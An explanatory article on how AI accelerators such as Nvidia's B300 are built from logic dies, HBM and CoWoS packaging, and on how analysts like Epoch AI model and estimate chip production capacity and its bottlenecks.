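# Modelling AI chip production capacity to forecast computing power

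## What is an AI accelerator made of, and who makes the parts?

Modelling AI chip production capacity means estimating how many AI chips the world's factories can make in a given period, and how much computing power AI developers could get from them. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a chip package designed for the very large volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, and the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

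Most of these designers don't own chip factories. They send their designs to contract manufacturers and buy memory from other companies. The number of accelerators in the world therefore depends on how much a few plants, mostly in East Asia, can produce, and any estimate of that number has to start with the parts.

Nvidia's B300, also sold as Blackwell Ultra, is a good example for tracing how an accelerator is made. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components dataset puts it at 63% of Nvidia's accelerator unit sales in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia expected to begin production shipments of its next platform, Rubin, in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year, a half-year that began in the summer of 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). According to Nvidia, the B300 has two logic dies with a combined 208 billion transistors, surrounded by eight stacks of memory totalling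 288 gigabytes.

### The logic dies

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) builds many copies of the same circuit side by side on the wafer, layer by layer. The finished wafer is then sawn into rectangles called dies. A logic die does calculations rather than storing data.

Every layer begins with lithography. A machine projects light from a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The pattern left in the coating determines where later chemical steps remove or add material. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength, so chipmakers make the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can weigh 165 tons. These use light at 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older machines.

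A lithography machine can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 mm at once, which limits the size of an ordinary die. Each of the B300's dies is about that big, so Nvidia uses two and connects them with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, which lets software treat the pair as a single chip.

TSMC makes these dies on a process node it calls 4NP. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, and a newer node fits more transistors into the same area. Node names such as N5 and N3 once referred to a physical length but no longer do. Despite its name, 4NP belongs to the N5 family, and Epoch AI counts and prices it as part of that family. Phone and computer chips use the same families of nodes, so they compete with accelerators for the same factory lines.

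Some dies are faulty because a stray particle or a slight error in one layer can ruin a circuit. The share that works is called the yield. It is lower for larger dies, which are more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI estimates that yields at advanced nodes are typically between 50% and 85%. Designers include spare circuits so that a die with a small fault can still be sold with the faulty part switched off.

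### The memory

An accelerator processes data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and laptops, that moves data much faster. The memory company makes DRAM wafers in its own factories, thins them, cuts thousands of tiny vertical holes through the silicon, fills the holes with copper and bonds the dies on top of one another. The copper columns carry data up and down the stack.

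The B300 has eight memory stacks, each twelve DRAM dies high, so one accelerator needs 96 memory dies for its two logic dies. Its 288 gigabytes of memory work out to 36 gigabytes per stack and 3 gigabytes per die. A correction note under Nvidia's description gives the number of stacks as twelve, which seems to confuse their number with their height. The slightly older B200 has eight stacks, according to TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has only 80 gigabytes of memory in total.

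Stacking also lowers yield, because one bad layer can spoil the layers above and below it. If each of twelve layers had a 99% chance of being added without a defect, only about 89% of the stacks would work. HBM is the most expensive part of the chip. For the accelerators of the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15% and logic dies 13%. The rest went to items such as the substrate and power delivery.

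### Packaging, testing and mounting

The logic dies and memory stacks must then be joined in one package. The B300's memory connection is 8,192 bits wide, 128 times the 64 bits of a standard desktop memory module, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry that many fine wires over so short a distance. TSMC instead uses a process called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, and then fixes the interposer to a substrate, a sturdier base that connects the package to the rest of the system. In its simplest form, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. The Blackwell chips use a newer variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest connections.

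A package that fails at this step wastes two good logic dies and eight good memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the older variant. Yields for CoWoS-L started lower, and although a design change had fixed the main problem by late 2024, the dataset still models them as somewhat below those of CoWoS-S.

Contract manufacturers then assemble, test and package Nvidia's final products. *Business*, the opening chapter of Nvidia's annual report, lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among them. Nvidia sells the B300 in standard servers of eight and in racks of 72.

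A common industry rule of thumb is that a logic wafer spends three months in the factory, or longer at the newest nodes. Epoch AI then allows one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it up, and about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Together these figures suggest that it takes five to six months to get from a blank wafer to a finished accelerator. The memory companies work in parallel, since the memory stacks must be ready before packaging can start.

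The timing of the later stages is less certain than such round numbers suggest. The *Methodology* puts completion of the logic wafer ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the same dataset puts it twelve weeks before, and a separate Epoch AI analysis of 2025 supply puts production of the logic dies about sixteen weeks before shipment. The choice makes little difference to an annual total, but it matters more for a single quarter when output is growing quickly.

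### Who supplies each part

Very few companies can do any of these jobs. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on the AI supply chain, measures the concentration of each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all the firms in a market. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. CoWoS-type packaging scores 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. HBM scored 4,174 on 2025 shares, about what two and a half equal firms would score. The HBM shares below are more recent and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

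| Part or equipment | Suppliers | Share of world supply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% together | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Logic wafers, 5 nm and finer | TSMC | About 90% | Epoch AI |
| HBM, by revenue, April to June 2026 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | About 90% | Akimitsu |

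The two figures for TSMC are estimates by market analysts. Epoch AI uses a range of 85% to 95% for logic because the usual 90% figure may include the older 7 nm node, which the big designers' current accelerators do not use. The exact number hardly affects the conclusion. Nvidia also buys wafers from Samsung, but TSMC makes the B300's logic dies.

Memory is the one part where the order of suppliers is changing. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimates third-quarter 2026 HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to a Korean news report (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). However, Bernstein inferred these sums from South Korean export statistics. Its growth rates for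 the quarter also imply that the two companies were nearly level in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, whereas Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's revenue about 50% above Samsung's. Bernstein and Counterpoint are evidently measuring slightly different things, so Samsung's lead is not yet well established.

The three suppliers' products are not interchangeable. Customers test and approve each company's HBM before they buy in volume, and a failed test can rule a supplier out for months. Kwon cites the research firm TrendForce, which reported that SK Hynix had signal problems in 2026 with HBM4, the newest generation. Customer approval was delayed, and the company switched some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM, which it could do because the two products start on similar production lines. The same three companies lead the DRAM market as a whole. In the third quarter of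 2026, Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese maker CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Logic and memory production both depend on EUV machines, which are factory equipment and not parts of the accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that large customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines to get more memory.

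A supplier in such a position can raise its price or fail to deliver. Akimitsu argues that failure to deliver is the serious danger when an input is a small share of a product's cost, because even a steep price rise barely changes the total. Memory is not a small share of an accelerator's component cost, but components are a small share of what buyers pay. Epoch AI puts the components of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at about $3,480, while the H100 itself sold for around $34,000 at its release in 2022. The comparison is rough because it sets one chip's cost against another's price, but the gap is wide. Designers can therefore absorb a rise in memory prices, but they cannot ship accelerators without memory.

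### What a bottleneck is

An accelerator needs its parts in fixed proportions, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A B300, for example, uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Suppose that in one month factories produce 200,000 working logic dies and 480,000 HBM stacks, and can package 80,000 units. There are enough logic dies for 100,000 B300s but only enough memory for 60,000. Output is therefore 60,000, and memory is the bottleneck, meaning the input that limits output. More logic dies would not help, but another 160,000 HBM stacks would raise output to 80,000, at which point packaging would become the bottleneck.

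The numbers are invented, but the industry followed the same pattern during 2025, when the tightest input moved from packaging to memory. Epoch AI writes that production "scales only as fast as the slowest link". Forecasting output therefore requires knowing the capacity of every link, including those that are not short today.

Governments restrict who may buy AI chips, so they want forecasts of production capacity. For instance, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, US licensing policy for H200 sales to China requires a showing that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, which nobody can judge without an estimate of that capacity. Researchers want forecasts because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so the number of accelerators that factories can make limits how quickly developers can scale up.

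## How does a model turn factory capacity into a number of chips?

Factories do not count their capacity in working dies and finished memory stacks. TSMC's lines have a capacity in wafers per month, for logic and for packaging alike, and analysts size the HBM market in gigabytes or dollars. A capacity model converts each supply into the number of accelerators it could support and takes the smallest result:

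Chips = the smallest of (chips the logic wafers allow, chips the packaging wafers allow, chips the HBM allows)

Economists call a model that combines inputs in fixed proportions a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who described whole economies this way. Most of the work in building one for chips is converting the capacity for each input into a number of chips.

### From wafers and gigabytes to chips

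Epoch AI uses three formulas in its components dataset to convert chips to components. The researchers start with estimated chip sales and calculate how much capacity those chips used.

Logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

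A forecaster who knows the capacity can rearrange each formula to solve for the number of chips. The first becomes chips = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield.

The number of dies per wafer depends on the size of the die. A common approximation is πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's usable diameter and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the rim cuts off. Epoch AI also allows for a 3 mm loss at the edge. With a usable diameter of 294 mm and a die of 800 mm², about the size of those in Nvidia's B200, the result is 62. Each B200 needs two dies, so one wafer holds enough for 31 chips. Epoch AI's figure for dies per wafer already includes that division, so using a raw die count in its place would double the estimated number of chips.

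*Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, uses the most common formula for die yield: die yield = (1 + DS/c)^−c. Here D is the number of defects per unit of area, S is the area of the die and c describes how strongly defects cluster. Suppose a process leaves 0.05 defects per square centimetre and c is 3, both invented values. An 800 mm² die then has a yield of 69%, and a 400 mm² die has a yield of 82%. Spare circuits in each die let designers achieve higher yields than the formula gives.

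To find the number of packages per wafer, Epoch AI arranges the logic dies and the 11 by 11 mm memory stacks, estimates the size of interposer they need and counts how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. Two 800 mm² dies and eight stacks cover nearly 2,600 mm², not counting the gaps between them. Rectangular interposers that large leave much of a round wafer unused.

The third formula includes the price per gigabyte only because published HBM market sizes are in dollars. A forecaster who knows the supply in gigabytes doesn't need the price. Otherwise, assuming a price 10% too high lowers the estimated number of chips by about 9%.

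### Why a failed package wastes good parts

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes packaging capacity as well as the good dies and memory inside it.

Each additional bond adds a chance of failure. In Feng and Ma's model, the yield of the bonding steps is y₂ⁿ × y₃, where y₂ is the chance that one die bonds correctly, n is the number of dies and y₃ is the chance that the interposer bonds correctly to the substrate. A B300 has two logic dies and eight memory stacks to attach. Even if nothing else went wrong, each of those ten bonds would have to succeed 99.5% of the time for 95% of the packages to work.

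Manufacturers can limit the waste by making the interposer first and attaching the dies last, so that they do not lose good dies to a flaw in the wiring. They also test dies before bonding, but some faulty dies still pass. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) gives the share of passed dies that work as YT ÷ (YT + (1 − Y)(1 − T)), where Y is the die yield and T the accuracy of the test. With a die yield of 70% and a test that is right 99% of the time, 0.4% of the dies that pass are faulty. Nearly 1% of two-die packages would then fail for that reason alone.

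Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging losses at about $1,000 for each working B200, within a wide range of $420 to $1,700. That is more than the two logic dies cost, at about $900. The losses are this large because a failed package wastes its memory as well as its dies. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. It also assumes that HBM costs about $15 per gigabyte, which brings the dies and memory together to nearly $3,800. At a packaging yield of 80%, Nvidia pays for 1.25 sets of these parts per working chip, which adds about $945.

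### A worked quarter

The supplies and yields in this example are invented round numbers, since companies publish few of the real ones. In one quarter, factories deliver 100,000 logic wafers, 130,000 packaging wafers and 450 million gigabytes of HBM. These all go into one type of chip, which has two logic dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. A logic wafer holds 62 dies, of which 70% work. A packaging wafer holds 14 packages, of which 95% work.

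Logic: 100,000 × 62 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.95 = 2.06 million chips

Packaging: 130,000 × 14 × 0.95 = 1.73 million chips

HBM: 450 million ÷ 288 × 0.95 = 1.48 million chips

HBM supply limits output to 1.48 million chips. Making that many uses 72% of the logic wafers and 86% of the packaging wafers. The table gives the limits set by HBM, logic wafers and packaging wafers, in millions of chips, after various changes.

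| Change | Logic limit | Packaging limit | HBM limit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 10% more logic wafers | 2.27 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 10% more HBM | 2.06 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 30% more HBM | 2.06 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 1.73 |
| Packaging yield of 98% | 2.13 | 1.78 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Adding 10% more logic capacity doesn't increase output, while adding 10% more HBM increases it by 10%. The gain from HBM stops once its supply has grown by about 16.5%, because packaging then becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that point, HBM and packaging have to grow together to raise output. To use all the logic wafers, the industry would need 39% more HBM and 19% more packaging.

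Packaging yield is the exception to the rule that only the scarce input matters, because it multiplies all three limits. Improving it from 95% to 98% raises output by about 3% whichever input is short. A better die yield would not raise output here, because logic is not the constraint.

When the inputs are uncertain, a model that averages each of the three limits and then takes the smallest will tend to forecast too many chips. Suppose the packaging limit and the HBM limit are each equally likely to be 1.4 million or 1.8 million chips, independently of each other. Each averages 1.6 million, but the smaller of the two is 1.4 million in three cases out of four, so expected output is 1.5 million. A model can avoid this bias by drawing the uncertain values at random many times, finding the smallest limit in each draw and averaging the results. Epoch AI makes 10,000 such draws for its estimates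 of component use.

The other is timing, because a chip's parts are made in different weeks. Epoch AI uses a lag of ten weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for memory and packaging, so it assigns 77% of the logic in a quarter's sales, and two-thirds of the memory and packaging, to the previous quarter. Designers can also save spare dies and memory for later, though not unused packaging capacity, so a quarter's output can exceed what that quarter's memory supply would allow. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in stock in January 2026, and Epoch AI's central assumption is that HBM made up half of the part attributable to GPUs.

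### Several chips, one set of factories

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all use the same factories, and each sells more than one chip, so the number of chips depends on which ones the factories make. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) consider TSMC moving a quarter of its 2026 smartphone wafers on the N3 node, about 109,000 wafers, to AI. They calculate that these would make about 0.7 million Nvidia Rubin GPUs or about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips, given enough memory and packaging. That is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer, compared with more than 20 chips per wafer in the worked quarter. One possible reason for the low Rubin figure is that Rubin systems also need N3 wafers for their central processors and network chips.

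The standard tool for several types of chip is a linear programme, which finds the largest possible total when every limit is a simple sum. Let xⱼ be the number of chips of type j, vⱼ the value of one such chip (in revenue, profit or computing power), aᵢⱼ the amount of input i that it uses, including losses, and bᵢ the supply of input i. The programme finds the non-negative xⱼ that maximise Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ while Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every input. With only one type of chip, the answer is the smallest of the three limits.

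Suppose the factories in the example quarter can also make a lean chip. It has the same two logic dies as the full chip but only 144 gigabytes of memory. Its package is smaller, so 18 fit on a packaging wafer, and buyers value it at 0.7 of a full chip. These numbers are invented too. The table shows how much value each chip yields from each input, measured in full chips.

| Value obtained from | Full chip | Lean chip |
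|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB of HBM | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| One packaging wafer | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| One logic wafer | 20.6 | 14.4 |

With the actual supplies, the best choice is a mix of 1.04 million full chips and 0.88 million lean ones, which uses all the memory and all the packaging. This mix is worth 1.66 million full chips. Making only full chips would use up the memory at 1.48 million, so the mix is worth 12% more. Making only lean chips would use up the logic at 2.06 million, which are worth only 1.44 million full ones. The factories would do best to make only lean chips if memory were the only limit, and only full chips if packaging or logic were.

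A linear programme also gives each input a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of it would add to output. When the factories make only full chips, another 1,000 GB of HBM adds 3.3 chips, and another packaging or logic wafer adds none. Once they can also make the lean chip, the 1,000 GB adds the equivalent of only 0.9 of a full chip, because packaging is now at capacity and the extra memory can only replace about twelve lean chips with nine full ones. An extra packaging wafer now adds the equivalent of 9.6 full chips. A second design therefore makes the scarcest input less critical, but it can create a second bottleneck.

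The shadow price of memory can far exceed its market price. At a packaging yield of 80%, each working B200 uses up 240 GB of memory, which costs $3,600 at $15 per gigabyte, and everything else in the chip costs about $2,800. Epoch AI cites selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. At the lower price, if memory is the only constraint, Nvidia could pay about $113 per gigabyte and still break even on one more chip. This is an upper bound because it leaves out design and software costs, and because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. Even so, the gap helps to explain the reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines.

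The low end of the price range depends on what the supplier could earn by making something else. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, or more so. They concluded that customers would probably have to pay more than the contract price for additional HBM.

No single planner runs the industry, so the output from a linear programme's best chip mix is an upper limit on what the factories could achieve. Long-term contracts and TSMC's choice of customers decide much of the actual allocation. Epoch AI doesn't have to model the mix for past quarters because it starts from estimated sales of each chip type, but a forecaster has to assume a mix or solve for one.

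Planners inside a chip factory do a similar calculation, although they usually take the mix of products as given. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) describes one such model. It starts from the number of wafers of each product due in the coming week and assigns the processing steps to machines so that the busiest group of machines has as little work as possible. If that group still has more work than it can finish in the week, it is the bottleneck and the factory cannot meet the demand.

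### When the recipe changes

Both versions of the model assume that each chip type needs a fixed number of dies on a given node, a fixed amount of memory and a particular kind of packaging. This is nearly true within a single quarter, because the wafers already in the factory carry a finished design. Over a year or two, designers can change these requirements, and a shortage gives them a reason to.

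Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, is the clearest case. Nvidia showed it in 2026 with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory in 16 stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. In July 2026, TrendForce listed four possible memory configurations in *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* and expected tests in the second half of the year to settle the choice. In August, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing at least three versions, some with less memory than planned, partly because it might not be able to buy enough. The sizes under test included 192 and 256 GB. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* a move from stacks of twelve memory dies to stacks of eight.

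Going from twelve layers to eight cuts memory by a third if the individual dies stay the same size. In the worked quarter, a cut from 288 to 192 GB per chip would raise the HBM limit from 1.48 million to 2.23 million chips. Output would rise only to 1.73 million, where packaging becomes the bottleneck, and about 100 million gigabytes of memory would go unused. Using all the memory and packaging capacity would require about 247 GB per chip. If designers cut memory in this way, a model that still assumed 288 GB per chip would forecast too few chips.

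However, a lean chip is not equivalent to a full one. Li (2026) notes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud companies and AI developers might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. A large model has to fit into the combined memory of the chips that run it, and 1.73 million lean chips could hold less in total than 1.48 million full ones.

The number of dies per chip can change too. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra, according to Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging*. The suspected cause was warping, in which the very large package bends slightly during manufacture and some dies lose contact with the wiring beneath them. Nvidia had not commented. A package with four logic dies and 16 memory stacks has 20 parts to attach, so if each bond succeeds 99.5% of the time, only about 90%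 of packages would work, even without warping. If Nvidia sells a two-die chip under the same name, the same logic wafers will make twice as many Rubin Ultras, each with half the logic silicon.

Recipes can change even when a product is about to ship. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in 2026 Nvidia lowered the listed memory of its eight-GPU Rubin board from 2.3 to 2 TB, or from 288 to about 250 GB per GPU. Nvidia gave no reason. TechRadar suggests that the memory stacks may be smaller, or that Nvidia may have switched off one stack in eight, as it did with a stack on the 80 GB H100. If the disabled stacks are faulty, Nvidia can sell packages that the conversion formulas count as scrap, so the formulas overstate the waste.

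When a company moves its chips to a new node, they draw on a different pool of capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the N5 family and its Rubin chips use N3, and Google's and Amazon's newest chips have also moved to N3. Spare N5 wafers can't be used for chips designed for N3, so a model needs a separate limit for each node. Packaging is becoming more flexible. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to other packaging companies, and that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's alternative, EMIB, to different degrees. A model that counts only TSMC's CoWoS wafers would understate packaging capacity.

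Some designs need neither HBM nor CoWoS, which are scarce. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025 for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. As announced, the chip has one logic die and 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. In the worked quarter, the idle 28% of logic wafers would be enough for about 1.2 million chips with one such die each. Making them would still use DRAM wafers that could otherwise go to HBM, because GDDR7 is also a form of DRAM.

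A forecaster can allow for such changes by entering every plausible design into the linear programme as a separate product. The hard part is then assigning a value to each design, because a chip that is nearly as good as a full one at processing prompts may be far worse at generating answers.

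## How are capacities estimated when companies do not publish them?

A capacity model needs supply figures, but chip manufacturers publish very few. TSMC reports its revenue by process node but not its wafer counts, and it doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity. Memory companies mention HBM sales on earnings calls, though not consistently. Among chip designers, Google doesn't disclose its TPU volumes, and Nvidia gives totals only occasionally.

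Analysts estimate unpublished capacities from revenue and inventories, which listed companies have to report. Epoch AI documents every step of this method for its components dataset, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its researchers estimate the world supply of each part and, separately, how much of it the four designers used, then divide use by supply.

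### Estimating supply

For logic, the starting point is TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 28% of its wafer revenue from N3 and 35% from N5. Epoch AI puts the N3 revenue at $8.01 billion and the price of an N3 wafer at $20,000:

$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 = about 400,000 wafers

The percentages apply only to wafer revenue. TSMC also sells packaging, testing and masks, and its total revenue for the quarter was $33.73 billion, according to TrendForce. Applying the 28% to that total would give 472,000 wafers, 18% too many. Finally, dividing the correct count by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90%, gives a world supply of roughly 445,000 N3 wafers. The same calculation for N5 uses a price of $17,500 per wafer.

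The wafer price is the weakest part of the estimate, because TSMC doesn't publish it and customers pay different amounts. Epoch AI uses a range of $17,000 to $22,000, so the same revenue could mean 471,000 wafers or 364,000. It also holds the price constant from quarter to quarter. That will get harder to defend, since TSMC was planning to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). A model that kept $20,000 while the average price rose to $23,000 would overestimate the number of wafers by 15%.

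TSMC does not report CoWoS revenue separately, so Epoch AI estimates capacity from analysts' figures for monthly capacity at the end of each year, assuming steady growth between them. Capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Using the midpoints, it grew by about 2,700 wafers a month during 2025. Adding up the months gives about 645,000 wafers for the year, rising from 125,000 in the first quarter to 198,000 in the last. The quarterly figures are less certain than they look because factories open in steps, so capacity does not grow steadily.

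The end points are not very solid either. They appear in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Nenni posted on the SemiWiki forum around the end of 2024, reproducing a newsletter called SEMI VISION. The post marks the 2025 and 2026 figures as estimates. Epoch AI's capacity figure for the end of 2025 is therefore largely a forecast from a year earlier, although Epoch AI also cites TrendForce for that date. TrendForce was predicting 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month by then, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025). Using the middle of that range as the end point would make the 2025 total 690,000 wafers and lower the four designers' share from 87% to about 81%.

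For HBM, the annual totals come from Micron, which put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs had $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI then estimates each quarter from a single supplier:

HBM market = the supplier's HBM revenue ÷ the supplier's market share

Dividing the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue of SK Hynix or Micron by that company's market share, from Counterpoint Research, gives an estimate of the whole HBM market. Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in its quarter ending in August 2025. If that was 21% of the market, the market was worth $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter. If it was 18%, the market was worth $11.1 billion. Using SK Hynix's revenue requires one more assumption, because the company has described HBM only as a rounded share of its DRAM revenue, such as 30% or 40%. The quarterly estimates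 add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, which fits the annual totals, but errors in different quarters could easily cancel out.

### Estimating demand

The other half of the calculation starts with an estimate of how many chips were sold. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products each quarter, and Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's managers say on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips.

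The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025, excluding China, to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Press and analyst reports of the H100's price range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some give the price of a bare chip and others a share of the price of a whole server.

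Google's TPUs take more steps to estimate because Google buys them through Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025, of which roughly 65% came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price per TPU by taking the estimated manufacturing cost of each generation and adding Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%, so the same spending could buy about 43% more chips at the lower margin.

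The mix of chip generations is also uncertain. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates of the TPU mix and Broadcom's margins after consulting experts. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their combined computing power rose by 36%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

Epoch AI then shifts demand earlier by the lags already mentioned, ten weeks for logic and eight for CoWoS and HBM. It measures these lags from different events to match its supply estimates. TSMC's revenue comes from shipped wafers, so a logic wafer counts when TSMC finishes it. CoWoS supply is measured as capacity, so a package counts when it enters the packaging line and starts using that capacity. The memory counts at the same time. These lags are typical values, and the plausible ranges are wide, at 8 to 14 weeks for logic and 8 to 16 for HBM.

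Sales figures also leave out chips that a designer has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods and $8.8 billion of part-built ones. Accountants record inventory at cost, so Epoch AI divides it by its own estimate of what each chip costs to make. It first subtracts about 700,000 H200s, at $3,480 each, that Nvidia reportedly hoped to sell in China, which leaves about $6.4 billion of finished goods. That would be a million B200s at around $6,400 each. Most of the chips are probably B300s, though, which cost more because they carry more memory, so the true number would be lower.

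Estimates depend on how far along part-built chips are. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Nvidia's part-built chips have already used memory and packaging capacity, because packaging and final assembly take much longer than testing and cutting the wafer. A separate Epoch AI analysis of 2025 supply assumes 50%, and nobody outside Nvidia can say which figure is closer.

For AMD, Epoch AI adds only unsold finished chips and the company's stock of memory, because part-built chips mostly show up in the next quarter's sales and including them would count some chips twice. For Google and Amazon, it projects sales for the first quarter of 2026, because outside partners make their chips and those partners' stocks don't appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheet. Epoch AI expects to have undercounted the memory they were holding.

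### Ranges, leftovers and quarters

Nearly every number in the method is a range, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation with 10,000 random draws, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results, with the median as the central estimate.

The width of such a range depends on whether the inputs vary together. In its separate analysis of 2025, Epoch AI draws every input independently. Suppose two chips each use 100,000 packaging wafers, give or take 20%. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 14%. If one mistaken belief about packaging yield affects both chips, the total is uncertain by 20%. The simulation also cannot account for a source of error that nobody included as an input.

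In some draws, the four designers use more of a part than the world made, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole, this happens in about 5% of draws for HBM and almost none for CoWoS.

Supply not attributed to the four designers goes into a row called "Other". It includes purchases by designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, idle capacity, stocks held by manufacturing partners, and errors. In the last quarter of 2024, "Other" reached 36% of HBM supply, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect. But "Other" is the difference between two large estimates, so a small error in either has a big effect on it. Using TrendForce's higher forecast of CoWoS capacity, for example, would raise "Other" from 13% of the 2025 total to about 19%. Even a value of zero wouldn't prove that the four designers had used all the supply.

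Annual figures are more reliable than quarterly ones, mainly because most timing errors move chips between quarters of the same year. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI estimates sales of 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 chips in the four quarters of 2025, and projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, give or take 30%. Its timing rule assigns two-thirds of the 390,000 and a third of the 335,000 to packaging in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 372,000 chips. If sales turn out 30% below the projection, the fourth-quarter packaging figure drops by 21%, but the 2025 packaging total, about 1.2 million, drops by only 6%.

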